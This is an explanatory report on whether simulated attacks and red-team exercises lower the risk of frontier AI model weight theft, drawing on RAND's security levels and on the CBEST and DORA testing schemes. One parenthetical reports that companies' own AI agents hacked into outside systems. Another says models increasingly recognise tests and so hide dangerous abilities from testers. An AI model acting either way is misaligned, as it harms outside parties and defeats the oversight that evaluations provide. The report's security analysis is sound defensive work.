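# Whether simulated cyberattacks and red-team exercises reduce the risk of AI model weight theft

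## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and the kinds of security test

An artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. The developer's computers adjust the weights during training, and the finished model uses them to turn a question into an answer. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the answers, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. AI companies employ or hire teams to carry out simulated attacks on their own staff, buildings and computers, to learn whether an outsider or a dishonest employee could steal the weights. These exercises require money and attention, and it is not obvious how much safer they make the weights.

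### Why a copy is worth stealing

A large model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Producing them costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models are old now, but training still costs far more than use. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the plan for how the weights fit together), though RAND thought an attacker might work this out from the weights.

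A thief can also run a stolen copy without supervision. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's servers, and further training can remove the refusals. This matters more as models improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A thief could run such models without those safeguards.

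Whether a stolen model loses value as better ones appear depends on what the thief wants it for, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. For a country that wants to catch up economically, the model does lose value, although it may still be worth years of progress. For someone who wants to do serious harm, a dangerous model remains just as dangerous after newer ones are released.

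The large size of model weights helps the defender. RAND expected a leading model's files to run to terabytes, and so expected unauthorised copying to be easier to notice or block than the loss of an idea. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, draws this contrast, explaining that a research insight is held in code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. The size of the weights also makes their theft a good subject for a simulated attack, since testers have a specific set of files to reach and try to copy out.

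### Theft, leaks and distillation

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without authorisation. Its last step is exfiltration, which means moving the stolen data out of the victim's systems. News reports often also use "weight theft" for two other ways of losing a model, which simulated break-ins do little to prevent.

One kind of loss is a leak by somebody who received the weights with permission. The two best-known losses are both of this kind. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online. Meta had been giving them to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, and planned to publish them anyway. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a client. Neither company was guarding the weights closely, and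 both had already shared them with outsiders before the leak, so there was no break-in for a red team to simulate.

The other is distillation, which means training a rival model on a better model's answers to a great many questions. The result imitates some of the original's abilities, but the distiller never holds the original's weights. Much of the recent American complaint about Chinese copying concerns this practice. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported a warning about it from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says that Anthropic's first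 disclosure concerned three Chinese laboratories and more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 accounts. The same article calls the newest allegations, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, unverified. Even if true, they describe customers abusing a service. The remedies are account checks and limits on what the service reveals, and a company that stopped all distillation could still have its weights stolen.

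Confirmed theft in the strict sense is much harder to find. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to gain illicit access to their weights. The Reuters dispatch on his letters, by Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, adds that the public knows of few cases in which hostile actors stole weights. (The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed in 2026 are a separate problem: there the companies' own AI agents had hacked into outside systems.)

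This short record cannot establish that thefts are rare, and it contains far too few cases to estimate a yearly rate. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, and intruders of that kind often go unnoticed for years. A careful thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

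### RAND's attackers and security levels

With so few cases to count, most analysis starts from what attackers could do. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, searched the literature for real attacks on other targets, and arrived at 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring somebody closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

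- Running unauthorised code on the company's machines, sometimes through a zero-day, a software weakness that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know.
- Compromising existing credentials, for example by tricking an employee out of a password.
- Undermining the access control system itself, say through a flaw in its encryption.
- Bypassing the main security system altogether, because somebody misconfigured it or left a less protected copy of the weights elsewhere.
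- AI-specific attacks, including flaws in machine-learning software. RAND puts distillation here too.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps, or inferring secrets from a machine's electricity use.
- Unauthorised physical access, from a planted device up to a military takeover.
- Supply chain attacks, which come in through software, equipment or vendors that the company trusts.
- Human intelligence: bribery, extortion, or getting an agent hired.

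Few of these are enough on their own to steal the weights. In Nevo's example, an attacker sends an employee a message that runs code on the employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, finds the weights and copies them out. A route is one complete way of reaching the weights and copying them, and a company has many. Protecting one route well does not make up for weakness on another, because an attacker can steal a forgotten second copy of the weights however well the first is protected. Some routes begin outside the company. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group that investigators tie to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a routine software update that some 18,000 organisations installed. The attackers singled out more than 200 of them for further attention and, by the estimate Nevo quoted, went unnoticed for about 14 months.

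The realistic routes depend on the attacker, so RAND defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the abilities of those below it. It also defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can likely stop an OC3 operation. The budgets and team sizes in the table are the rough figures that Nevo gave in the interview. The last column shows one of the many measures RAND lists for each level.

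| Class and matching level | Who the attackers are | Rough resources for one operation | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everybody | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Staff need a second proof of identity to log in |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
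| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Thousands of people, perhaps $1 billion | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

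OC3 puts insiders, who have legitimate access and steal or help a thief, in the same category as ransomware gangs, though the two have little in common. RAND grouped them because both get past the first line of defence and because stopping either costs about the same. Nevo illustrated the insider risk with an example. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each is trustworthy. If each employee's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 64 per cent that at least one is a potential thief. Nobody has measured the 98 per cent, and Nevo thought it generous, but the calculation explains why RAND wants fewer people to have such access.

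Each security level is defined by which attackers will likely fail, while its list of measures is expert opinion about what it takes to stop them. RAND's experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thought the second view slightly overstated. He also met experts who were more optimistic than either group and trusted standard industry practice to stop even the most capable states, but he said known attacks rule that out. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and it offered the lists as guidance without claiming they were a complete standard. A company that installs every measure on the SL3 list therefore still needs someone to attempt a theft to find out whether a crime syndicate would fail.

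### Six kinds of test

People in the field use "red-teaming" for more than one kind of security test. RAND's lists put red-teaming and penetration testing under a single heading, with requirements that increase from SL2 upwards. The differences matter here because each kind of test produces different evidence.

A red-team exercise is a simulated attack, with a set goal, on an organisation's people, buildings and systems. At an AI company, the obvious goal is for the testers to reach the model weights and show that they could take a copy out. They look for any route that works. Most of the defenders usually do not know that an exercise is under way, so it also tests whether anyone notices the attack.

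A penetration test is narrower. The company names a system, usually tells the staff who run it about the test, and asks the testers to find its exploitable weaknesses. The testers produce a list of things to fix. Fixing them, called remediation, is a separate job that the company may not finish. In a bug bounty, the company promises to pay outsiders who report weaknesses in the products or systems it names. Bounty hunters are numerous and work all year, but they are paid for each flaw, so they have little reason to combine several into a theft. They are also not allowed to bribe an employee or enter a data centre.

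Phishing drills and tabletop exercises test people. In a phishing drill, the company sends its staff imitation fraudulent emails and counts who clicks and who reports them. In a tabletop exercise, managers, lawyers and security staff talk through an imagined theft without carrying out any attack. They discuss questions such as who has the authority to shut down a cluster at night and who calls the police.

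Model red-teaming is very different from the first of these, despite the shared name. Testers try to get the model itself to produce harmful outputs, such as instructions for a weapon. The results help show how harmful a theft would be, but not whether one would succeed, so a company can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a new model without having tested the security around its weights. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which can hide dangerous abilities from testers.

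If the forgotten copy sits on an old research server with a weak login, a penetration test of the main weight store will miss it because that server is outside the agreed scope. A bounty hunter might find it if the server faces the internet and the company's rules allow the search. A phishing drill gives some idea of how many employees would hand over a password, but not whether any of those passwords opens this server. A tabletop exercise may reveal that nobody in the room knows where all the copies are. A red team has the best chance of finding and using the server because it can take any route. But it has only a few weeks or months and will follow the routes it considers promising, so if it gets in another way first, it may not find the old server.

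That example also shows why counting findings is not enough to judge an exercise's value. A red team that steals a mock set of weights has found one working route. The risk falls only if the company closes that route or learns to catch the next intruder, and if real attackers cannot simply take another route. How far it falls will differ between classes of attacker, because their starting chances are so far apart. RAND (2024) estimated in its press release that an amateur had less than a 20 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state had more than an 80 per cent chance.

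A fair measure must also compare the same company with and without the exercises. Firms that pay for red-team exercises tend to pay for guards, encryption and good engineers as well, so comparing them with a careless competitor would attribute the benefits of all these to the exercises. The measure must count only theft of the weights, not a stolen laptop or a few leaked emails. It must also specify a period, since a theft that is unlikely this month may be likely over ten years.

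Let *p*₀ be the chance that a given class of attacker obtains a company's weights within a year if the company runs no exercises, and *p*₁ the chance if the same company runs them. The question is how much lower *p*₁ is than *p*₀. The absolute reduction is *p*₀ − *p*₁, and the relative reduction is that difference divided by *p*₀. With invented figures, a fall from 10 per cent to 8 per cent is an absolute reduction of two percentage points and a relative reduction of one fifth. A fall from 90 per cent to 72 per cent is also a relative reduction of one fifth, but the company is still likely to lose its weights, so we need both measures.

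## How a simulated attack on an AI company is run

Financial supervisors have published the most detailed procedures for red-team exercises, and an AI company can follow most of their steps with the weights as the target instead of a payment system. In Britain, the Bank of England and its fellow regulators have run the CBEST scheme since 2014. The Bank's implementation guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024), describes it step by step. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo similar tests, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* sets out the method. That method mirrors TIBER-EU, an older framework that firms may still use where it is consistent with the law.

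Both schemes call their exercises threat-led or intelligence-led penetration testing, but these are red-team exercises in the sense used here because the testers attack the whole organisation.

| | CBEST (United Kingdom) | Threat-led testing under DORA (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that take part | Firms the regulators select, firms that ask for a test, and firms recovering from an incident | Systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, and the largest payment firms, insurers and trading venues, unless the authority exempts them |
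| What starts a test | A request from the regulator, or the firm's own request with the regulator's agreement; no fixed interval | A notice from the authority |
| Length of the attack phase | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Testers | Outside companies that the Bank of England has accredited | Outside companies or, with approval, the firm's own staff; outsiders at least every third test |
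| Supervisor's role | Names the services to test, comments on the attack plan, follows up the fixes | Assigns at least two test managers, approves the scope and the plan, issues an attestation |

An in-house team has a conflict of interest, since its employer may not welcome bad news. The EU rules therefore require the firm to have a policy on such conflicts. An outside company must still supply the research on likely attackers. A CBEST exercise takes 9 to 12 months on average, and the attack takes up less than half of that time.

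### Who knows, and what they put in scope

An exercise begins with a small group inside the company that knows about it, which the Bank of England calls the control group. It should consist of a few senior people at the top of the chain that handles security alarms, and usually one expert on each system being tested. If the testers set off an alarm, it will then reach someone who can stop the escalation before a colleague calls the police or shuts down a service.

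Everyone else works as normal. The European Commission reasons that defenders who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would alter the result. To keep the test secret, both schemes give each exercise a code name. Under CBEST, the assessors interview the firm's own threat researchers only after the attack is over, because the interviews could reveal it.

Secrecy also makes it harder to call off an alarm. The control group must first be sure that the testers caused it, since a real intruder could be at work in the same weeks. The testers report progress only about once a week, so they also need to keep a running log of what they did and when, which the control group can check as soon as an alarm is raised.

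The control group then agrees the scope. Under CBEST, the regulator names the important business services, the firm proposes the systems behind them, and the two agree what the testers will try to do to each system. The Bank of England lists several ways a firm can cheat to get a flattering result: leaving vulnerable or important systems out of scope, warning the people who run the systems, altering the final report, and putting pressure on the testers. Testers who suspect any of this must tell the regulator. An AI company that orders an exercise voluntarily would have to give its testers someone else to tell, such as a board member.

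A company can also make the scope too narrow by accident if it lists the systems to be tested and forgets a server that holds a copy of the weights. It can avoid this by defining the scope as "any copy of the weights, wherever it is."

### Choosing the attacker and the rules

The company next decides whom the testers will imitate. In both schemes, a threat intelligence provider, separate from the testers, studies the firm as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, exposed servers and revealing posts by employees. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack. An EU firm then uses this work to select at least three scenarios, at most one of which may be based on an imagined future threat instead of a known one.

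An AI company would make a similar choice among RAND's classes of attacker. One scenario might have a crime syndicate (OC3) trying to get in from outside, another a bribed researcher, and a third a state-backed group (OC4) coming through a supplier. Each scenario tests different defences, so a company that ran only the first would learn little about how well it could stop the other two attacks.

The research behind the scenarios is often less thorough than a real attacker's. A state group may prepare for months and can break the law, while the provider must work legally and has about four weeks in the EU scheme or ten under CBEST. The Bank of England says knowledge of internal networks is often the hardest to obtain legally, so the firm gives the provider an overview of the systems in scope. EU firms must also consider whether the testers think a scenario is feasible. This is sensible, but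 it can favour attackers the testers know how to imitate over those the company has most reason to fear.

The rules of engagement turn the scenarios into a written plan. An EU plan lists the techniques the testers may and may not use, the ethical limits on deceiving staff, the expected paths of attack, and the help the control team (the EU's name for the control group) will give if the testers get stuck. The testers also need the company's legal permission, since without it they could be breaking Britain's Computer Misuse Act. If the rules are vague, testers may damage something or hold back from a step that a thief would take.

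### A dummy file in place of the weights

The plan also sets flags, which are specific objectives that show how far the testers got. For a company worried about weight theft, the natural flag is a dummy file that stands in for the weights. The testers succeed if they copy it to their own machine outside the company. They can then prove that theft is possible without taking the real weights out of safe storage.

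The dummy is a fair substitute only if it sits in the same storage as the real file, behind the same permissions and monitoring. It should also be the same size, because otherwise testers could report a theft that a limit on outgoing data would have stopped. For example, one option in RAND's list for SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, lets each approved researcher take 1 gigabyte a month out of a secure environment. A researcher could remove a 1-gigabyte dummy in a month without breaking that limit. Some leading models already fill 1 terabyte or more, which would take at least 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove at the same rate. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial copies may work well enough, but even a tenth would take one researcher more than eight years.

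Ending the exercise when the testers reach the server is a mistake, because the company learns that they could read the weights but not whether they could have got terabytes of data out unnoticed.

### The attempt

The attack has three parts, which the European Commission calls "in, through, and out". The testers enter the organisation's systems, move through them to the target, carry out the agreed action and leave. Starting from outside with no help is the most realistic approach, but it is slow, and the testers may spend most of their allotted weeks trying to get in.

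Both schemes therefore allow a leg-up, in which the control group helps the testers reach the next stage, for example by giving them access to an internal network or information they had no time to discover. An exercise can also begin with assumed access, as if the attacker were already inside. For an insider scenario, the Bank of England suggests using real user profiles and live devices, partly to make security staff less likely to spot the simulation. The Bank values these scenarios because a firm's defences may be weaker inside its network than at the edge.

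This kind of help changes what a test result means. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker gets in, *b* the chance that they then reach the weights, and *c* the chance that they then get a copy out. The chance of theft by that route is *a* × *b* × *c*. With invented figures of 10, 50 and 50 per cent, an outsider would succeed 2.5 per cent of the time. A team that starts with an employee's account skips the first step and would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Its success is evidence about *b* and *c* but not *a*, so anyone reading that the testers stole the weights needs to know where they started. Both schemes require the testers to record any leg-ups. A dishonest employee already has an account, so for that attacker *a* is 1 and a test that starts with an account covers the whole route.

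Sometimes a defender notices the testers partway through. The company learns something useful from this, but it may have to cut the exercise short. Under the EU rules, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and defenders may continue together, for instance through "catch-and-release", where the testers resume after each detection. Time spent this way counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a firm can meet the minimum even if its defenders knew about the test for part of that time.

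### Report, replay and repair

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders that it took place. EU testers have four weeks to deliver their report, and CBEST testers usually deliver a draft within two. An EU report has to list the flags the testers reached and missed, the attack paths that worked and failed, and the root cause of each successful attack. CBEST testers also give an opinion on how much further they could have gone with more time and money, since a real attacker would not stop after 14 weeks.

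The defenders then write their own report. In the EU scheme, they go through the attack step by step and list what they detected, with log entries as evidence. Comparing the two reports shows which parts of the attack the defenders missed and which warnings they saw but misjudged. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, testers and defenders replay it together and try things the testers had no time for. Without the replay, the defenders receive a list of faults but don't learn how the attack would have looked on their screens.

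The company then writes a remediation plan. For each finding, an EU firm must state the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed fix and when it should be completed, who is responsible, and the risk of not fixing it. The root cause matters most. After deleting an exposed copy of the weights that testers found, for example, a company may prevent another by finding out why a researcher was able to make it.

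The reporting deadlines are long for a company with an open route to its weights. The defenders have ten weeks to write their report, and the remediation plan is due eight weeks after the authority has accepted both reports. A firm that used all the time allowed would submit its plan more than 18 weeks after the attack ended, though it can start repairs sooner. Under CBEST, a threat intelligence provider that finds a serious weakness during its research must tell the control group at once. The firm may then fix the weakness immediately, and the testers can still simulate it later so that the disclosure doesn't set them back.

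Neither scheme requires a retest, in which testers repeat the attack after the repairs. CBEST supervisors follow the remediation plan for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm officially confirms the completion of each fix. EU authorities issue an attestation that records the dates, the functions tested and whether the firm used its own testers, but it does not have to record how well the firm did. The closest equivalent to a retest is a CBEST exercise that the regulator requests after a real incident, partly to validate the repairs. An AI company would do well to add a retest, since a fix recorded as complete may not work, and the original testers could repeat their successful route much faster than they found it.

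The British regulators also pool anonymised findings so that firms can learn from each other's tests, most recently in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*. The tested firms often configured their systems poorly, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

### What RAND asks for at each level

The financial rules describe how to run an exercise but don't specify how strong the testers should be relative to a foreign intelligence service. RAND's lists for AI companies partly address this by specifying who should do the testing and how much access they should have, though they cover procedure in less detail. Each level in the lists includes everything in the levels below it.

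At SL1, the company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review and penetration-test the system before the company considers it secure. The company also runs a bug bounty and sends its staff imitation phishing messages. These measures are meant to stop opportunistic professionals, who usually move on if the obvious weaknesses are fixed.

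The largest change comes at SL3. The security team runs penetration tests continuously, with special attention to the software through which staff use the weights, and the company also has the physical security of its buildings tested. It brings in an elite outside team with substantial funding for complicated attacks. The team's members would commonly come from groups such as Google's Project Zero, which searches for unknown software flaws. They receive the system's design and code, an employee's credentials so they can imitate an insider, and anything else that would let them test another part of the system.

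This is far more help than a crime syndicate would have. If a team with the code and an employee's password fails to reach the weights, a syndicate without either would probably fail too. If the team succeeds, it has found a real weakness, but one that a syndicate might never find.

SL3 also introduces independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the whole system as failing if any layer fails, even though the remaining layers would still protect the weights. This strict standard makes sense because an attacker with a zero-day may be able to defeat one layer without warning, and the company needs to know that the next one works. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so higher levels require more testing.

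At SL4, where the opponents are leading state-backed groups, the outside testers need a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. They also test the physical security around the weights. SL4 adds two kinds of exfiltration test. In the manual kind, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and searches for ways to get information out, and the company then deals with the routes the team finds. This sets *a* and *b* to 1 in the earlier formula and concentrates on *c*. In the automated kind, software inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself and to contact a machine on the internet. It will not find a new kind of route, but because it runs all the time, it can reveal a wrongly configured connection soon after somebody makes the mistake, while a yearly exercise might find it eleven months later.

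SL5 adds a dedicated team of top specialists who look for zero-days and other weaknesses in the systems that protect the weights. This work is more like research than a simulated attack, because a company facing the most capable states has to find unknown flaws before those states do. RAND doesn't say how often the outside team should run its exercises at any level, and it doesn't measure how much each test helps.

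### Risks that the exercise creates

A simulated attack can make a real theft easier because the company gives outsiders access to its systems, pays them to write down its weaknesses, and lets them install attack tools. An intelligence service that wanted the weights might find it simpler to rob or recruit a tester than to break into the company's systems.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, identifies seven categories of risk from outside access. It focuses on organisations that test how AI models behave, but several of the categories also apply to hired attackers, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after the work is over. Drawing on familiar security principles, the paper recommends giving outsiders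 only the access and data their task needs, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that someone will breach the arrangement. It divides the duties between developer and evaluator, since a company's controls are of little help if the evaluator is careless with a password. The framework is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so it too reflects judgement rather than a record of what has prevented thefts.

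The principle of minimal access conflicts with RAND's wish to give an elite team almost anything it asks for. RAND's lists contain a similar tension at SL4, where no third party may ever have access to the weights or the protected area around them, yet a team must try to get information out of that area. A company could use its own staff for those attempts, or let outsiders attack a replica that contains only the dummy file. A replica is safer, but it may lack a misconfigured connection that makes the real system vulnerable.

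Vetting the testers reduces the risk further. For an outside team, EU rules require a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, five references from earlier work, and insurance against misconduct and negligence. If a firm uses its own staff, they must have worked there, or for an IT provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months. These requirements screen out incompetent testers and new hires, but they would not necessarily expose a spy who was willing to wait until they qualified. Insurance that pays for an outage also would not recover a stolen copy of the weights.

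A red-team report on an AI company describes working routes to its model weights, and until the company closes those routes, the report is nearly as useful to a thief as to the defenders. The Bank of England tells firms to remove staff names, network addresses and system names before they send reports to the regulator. Inside the firm, only the control group sees the final threat intelligence reports until the exercise is over. RAND's SL4 list treats details of the weight security system as sensitive, so documents about it should be stored securely and discussed only in places considered secure. Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of the exercise, however, because the engineers who have to fix a weakness need to know what it is.

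Testers also need to protect their tools. In December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that intruders it believed were state-sponsored had stolen tools that its red teams used to test clients. FireEye published ways to detect the tools so that others could defend against them. Tools left behind in a client's network are also dangerous, because a later intruder could use them to get in. The European Commission therefore requires testers to shut down their remote-control channels, remove backdoors and malware, and securely delete any passwords they captured. It also requires their tools to have kill switches tied to the scope and dates of the test.

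Finally, tests can cause damage. Both schemes normally use live systems, because a copy may not have the faults of the original, and the European Commission warns of crashes, interrupted services and lost or disclosed data. Defenders may also cause damage if they believe the attack is real and shut something down. The control team assesses these risks beforehand and can suspend the test at any sign of serious harm. At an AI company, an interrupted training run could be expensive, so the control team may want to keep testers away from a training cluster while it is busy. But a thief could still attack the cluster then, and its defences will go untested if testers must always avoid it.

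## How finding and fixing weaknesses lowers the risk

An exercise lowers the risk of theft most directly when testers find a way to the weights and the company closes it. This works only if a real attacker would have used that weakness, the company fixes it before the attack, and the attacker has no equally good alternative. If any of these conditions fails, the risk stays the same, no matter how many weaknesses the testers find.

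Suppose testers find a forgotten copy of the weights on an old research server. Giving the server a stronger password won't stop a thief who planned to bribe an engineer instead. It also won't help if the company takes a year to make the change and the thief comes in the third month, or if a second server has the same fault. And if the company was about to retire the server anyway, the test adds only a few weeks of protection.

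### Ten routes to the weights

An invented example shows how much repairs might lower the risk. An attacker has ten routes to the weights and tries all of them over a year. Each has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of theft is about 65 per cent. If testers find five of the routes beforehand and the company fixes four of them, six routes remain and the chance of theft falls to 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 per cent.

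Closing 40 per cent of the routes has therefore cut the risk by 28 per cent. The cut is smaller than 40 per cent because an attacker who would have succeeded by a closed route may still succeed by an open one. For the same reason, each repair lowers the risk by more than the one before. Closing the first of ten routes lowers the chance of theft by about 4 percentage points, while closing the last lowers it by 10.

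The result also depends on how the attacker behaves. Some attackers can make only one attempt. If such an attacker picks a route at random, the four repairs reduce the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, a cut of 40 per cent. If the attacker can see which routes are still open and picks one of those, the repairs leave the chance at 10 per cent.

The attacker's skill matters even more. The table repeats the calculation for attackers who try every route but have different chances on each.

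| Chance of success on each route | Chance of theft with ten routes open | Chance of theft with six open | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 39% |
| 10% | 65% | 47% | 28% |
| 30% | 97% | 88% | 9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 1.5% |

The same four repairs remove more than a third of the risk from a weak attacker and almost none of the risk from a very strong one. Even if the company closed nine of the ten routes, the attacker in the bottom row would still succeed half the time. In percentage points, the risk falls most for attackers in the middle of the table, who are skilled enough to be a serious threat but not to succeed almost regardless of the repairs.

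Real attack routes are unlikely to be equally likely to succeed. Suppose one of the ten gives the attacker a 50 per cent chance and the other nine give 4 per cent each. The total chance of theft is again 65 per cent. If the company's four repairs include the best route, the chance drops to 22 per cent, a cut of two thirds. If they miss it, the chance is still 59 per cent, a cut of only 9 per cent. When testers find routes at random, the average result is about 44 per cent, close to the 47 per cent of the original example, but each company ends up with either 22 or 59 per cent after the same number of findings.

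A route that is easy for a thief is often easy for a tester too, which is some reason for optimism. But a thief's best route may be one that testers are not allowed to try, such as bribery.

### Why one test is not enough

Engineers add servers, change permissions and install software all year, and some of these changes create new weaknesses. Let *L* be the number of new weaknesses per year, *T* the time between tests in years, and *e* the share of open weaknesses that each test removes. That share is the fraction the testers find times the fraction of those that the company fixes. In the ten-route example, it was 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

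Let *A* be the number of weaknesses still open just after a test. By the next test, *L*·*T* more have appeared, and a share 1 − *e* of the total survives it. In the long run the number left after each test settles where *A* = (1 − *e*)(*A* + *L*·*T*), which gives *A* = *L*·*T*·(1/*e* − 1). Between tests the number rises steadily from *A* to *A* + *L*·*T*, so the long-run average is halfway between the two:

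average number open = *L*·*T*·(1/*e* − 1/2)

If a system gains 12 new weaknesses a year and each test leads to fixes for half of those open, yearly tests leave an average of 18 open, rising from 12 just after a test to 24 just before the next. Quarterly tests leave an average of 4.5. If each open weakness gave an attacker a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights over a year, the chance of theft would be about 17 per cent with yearly tests and 4 per cent with quarterly ones.

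More thorough tests can reduce weaknesses as much as more frequent ones. Raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the yearly average from 18 to 9, the same reduction as testing twice a year. But even a yearly test that removed every weakness would leave an average of six, since new ones start to appear the next day.

The comparison between yearly and quarterly tests is also a little unfair, because it assumes each quarterly test is as thorough as the yearly one, which means about four times the work. If the company instead splits one yearly test into four smaller ones, each removes about 16 per cent of the open weaknesses, so four in a row would remove half of them if no new ones appeared. The average number of open weaknesses then drops only from 18 to about 17, so most of the gain from quarterly testing comes from the extra work. Spreading the same work over the year does keep the number steadier,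 between about 16 and 19, which helps against an attacker who can wait for a month when more weaknesses are open.

The formula ignores weaknesses that disappear without a test, for example because a vendor issues a patch, so it overstates the backlog at a well-run company. It also treats every weakness as equally easy to find, which makes it understate the backlog. A team that overlooks a weakness once may well overlook it again, and the hardest weaknesses to find can stay open through many tests. This is a reason to change the testers from time to time.

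### Whether testers and attackers find the same things

Overlap between finders is easiest to measure for software flaws, because researchers can check whether two people found the same one. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of 207 exploits, or code that takes advantage of a flaw. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a research group that the study calls BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart thought them fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, and found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76 per cent in a typical year, and 40 per cent over all 14 years.

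This is close to what a company needs to know, which is how many of an attacker's flaws defenders will find. The yearly figure is low even though it covers everyone who searches for flaws and discloses them, whereas a company has one team with a few weeks. If the testers in the ten-route example found and closed only one of the ten routes, the chance of theft would fall from 65 per cent to 61 per cent.

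The 5.76 per cent figure is uncertain because the yearly values behind it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Ablon and Bogart also estimated, from the 127 exploits with usable dates, that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. If flaws became public at a constant rate, that average would mean about 13 per cent did so each year, roughly double the 5.76 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the lower figure is a median across years and its base includes exploits whose status they could not determine.

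Others have questioned the data. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits, put their average life closer to one year and said he had seen a range from one month to three years. A shorter life does not necessarily mean that defenders find more flaws, because an exploit can also stop working when a vendor happens to rewrite the code. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the collection small and possibly unusual, and said that public disclosure is a poor measure of how often a rival state secretly finds the same flaw. That last problem is serious for a government deciding whether to keep a flaw to itself, but it matters less to a company, which wants to know what defenders find.

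In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how many flaws reported to a vendor were also reported by a different party. Their records covered four widely used pieces of software, and nearly all concerned flaws of high or critical severity. Of the 2,679 records, 340 (12.7 per cent) had at least one independent duplicate.

| Software | Flaws in the sample | Flaws reported by a second party | Rate |
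|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

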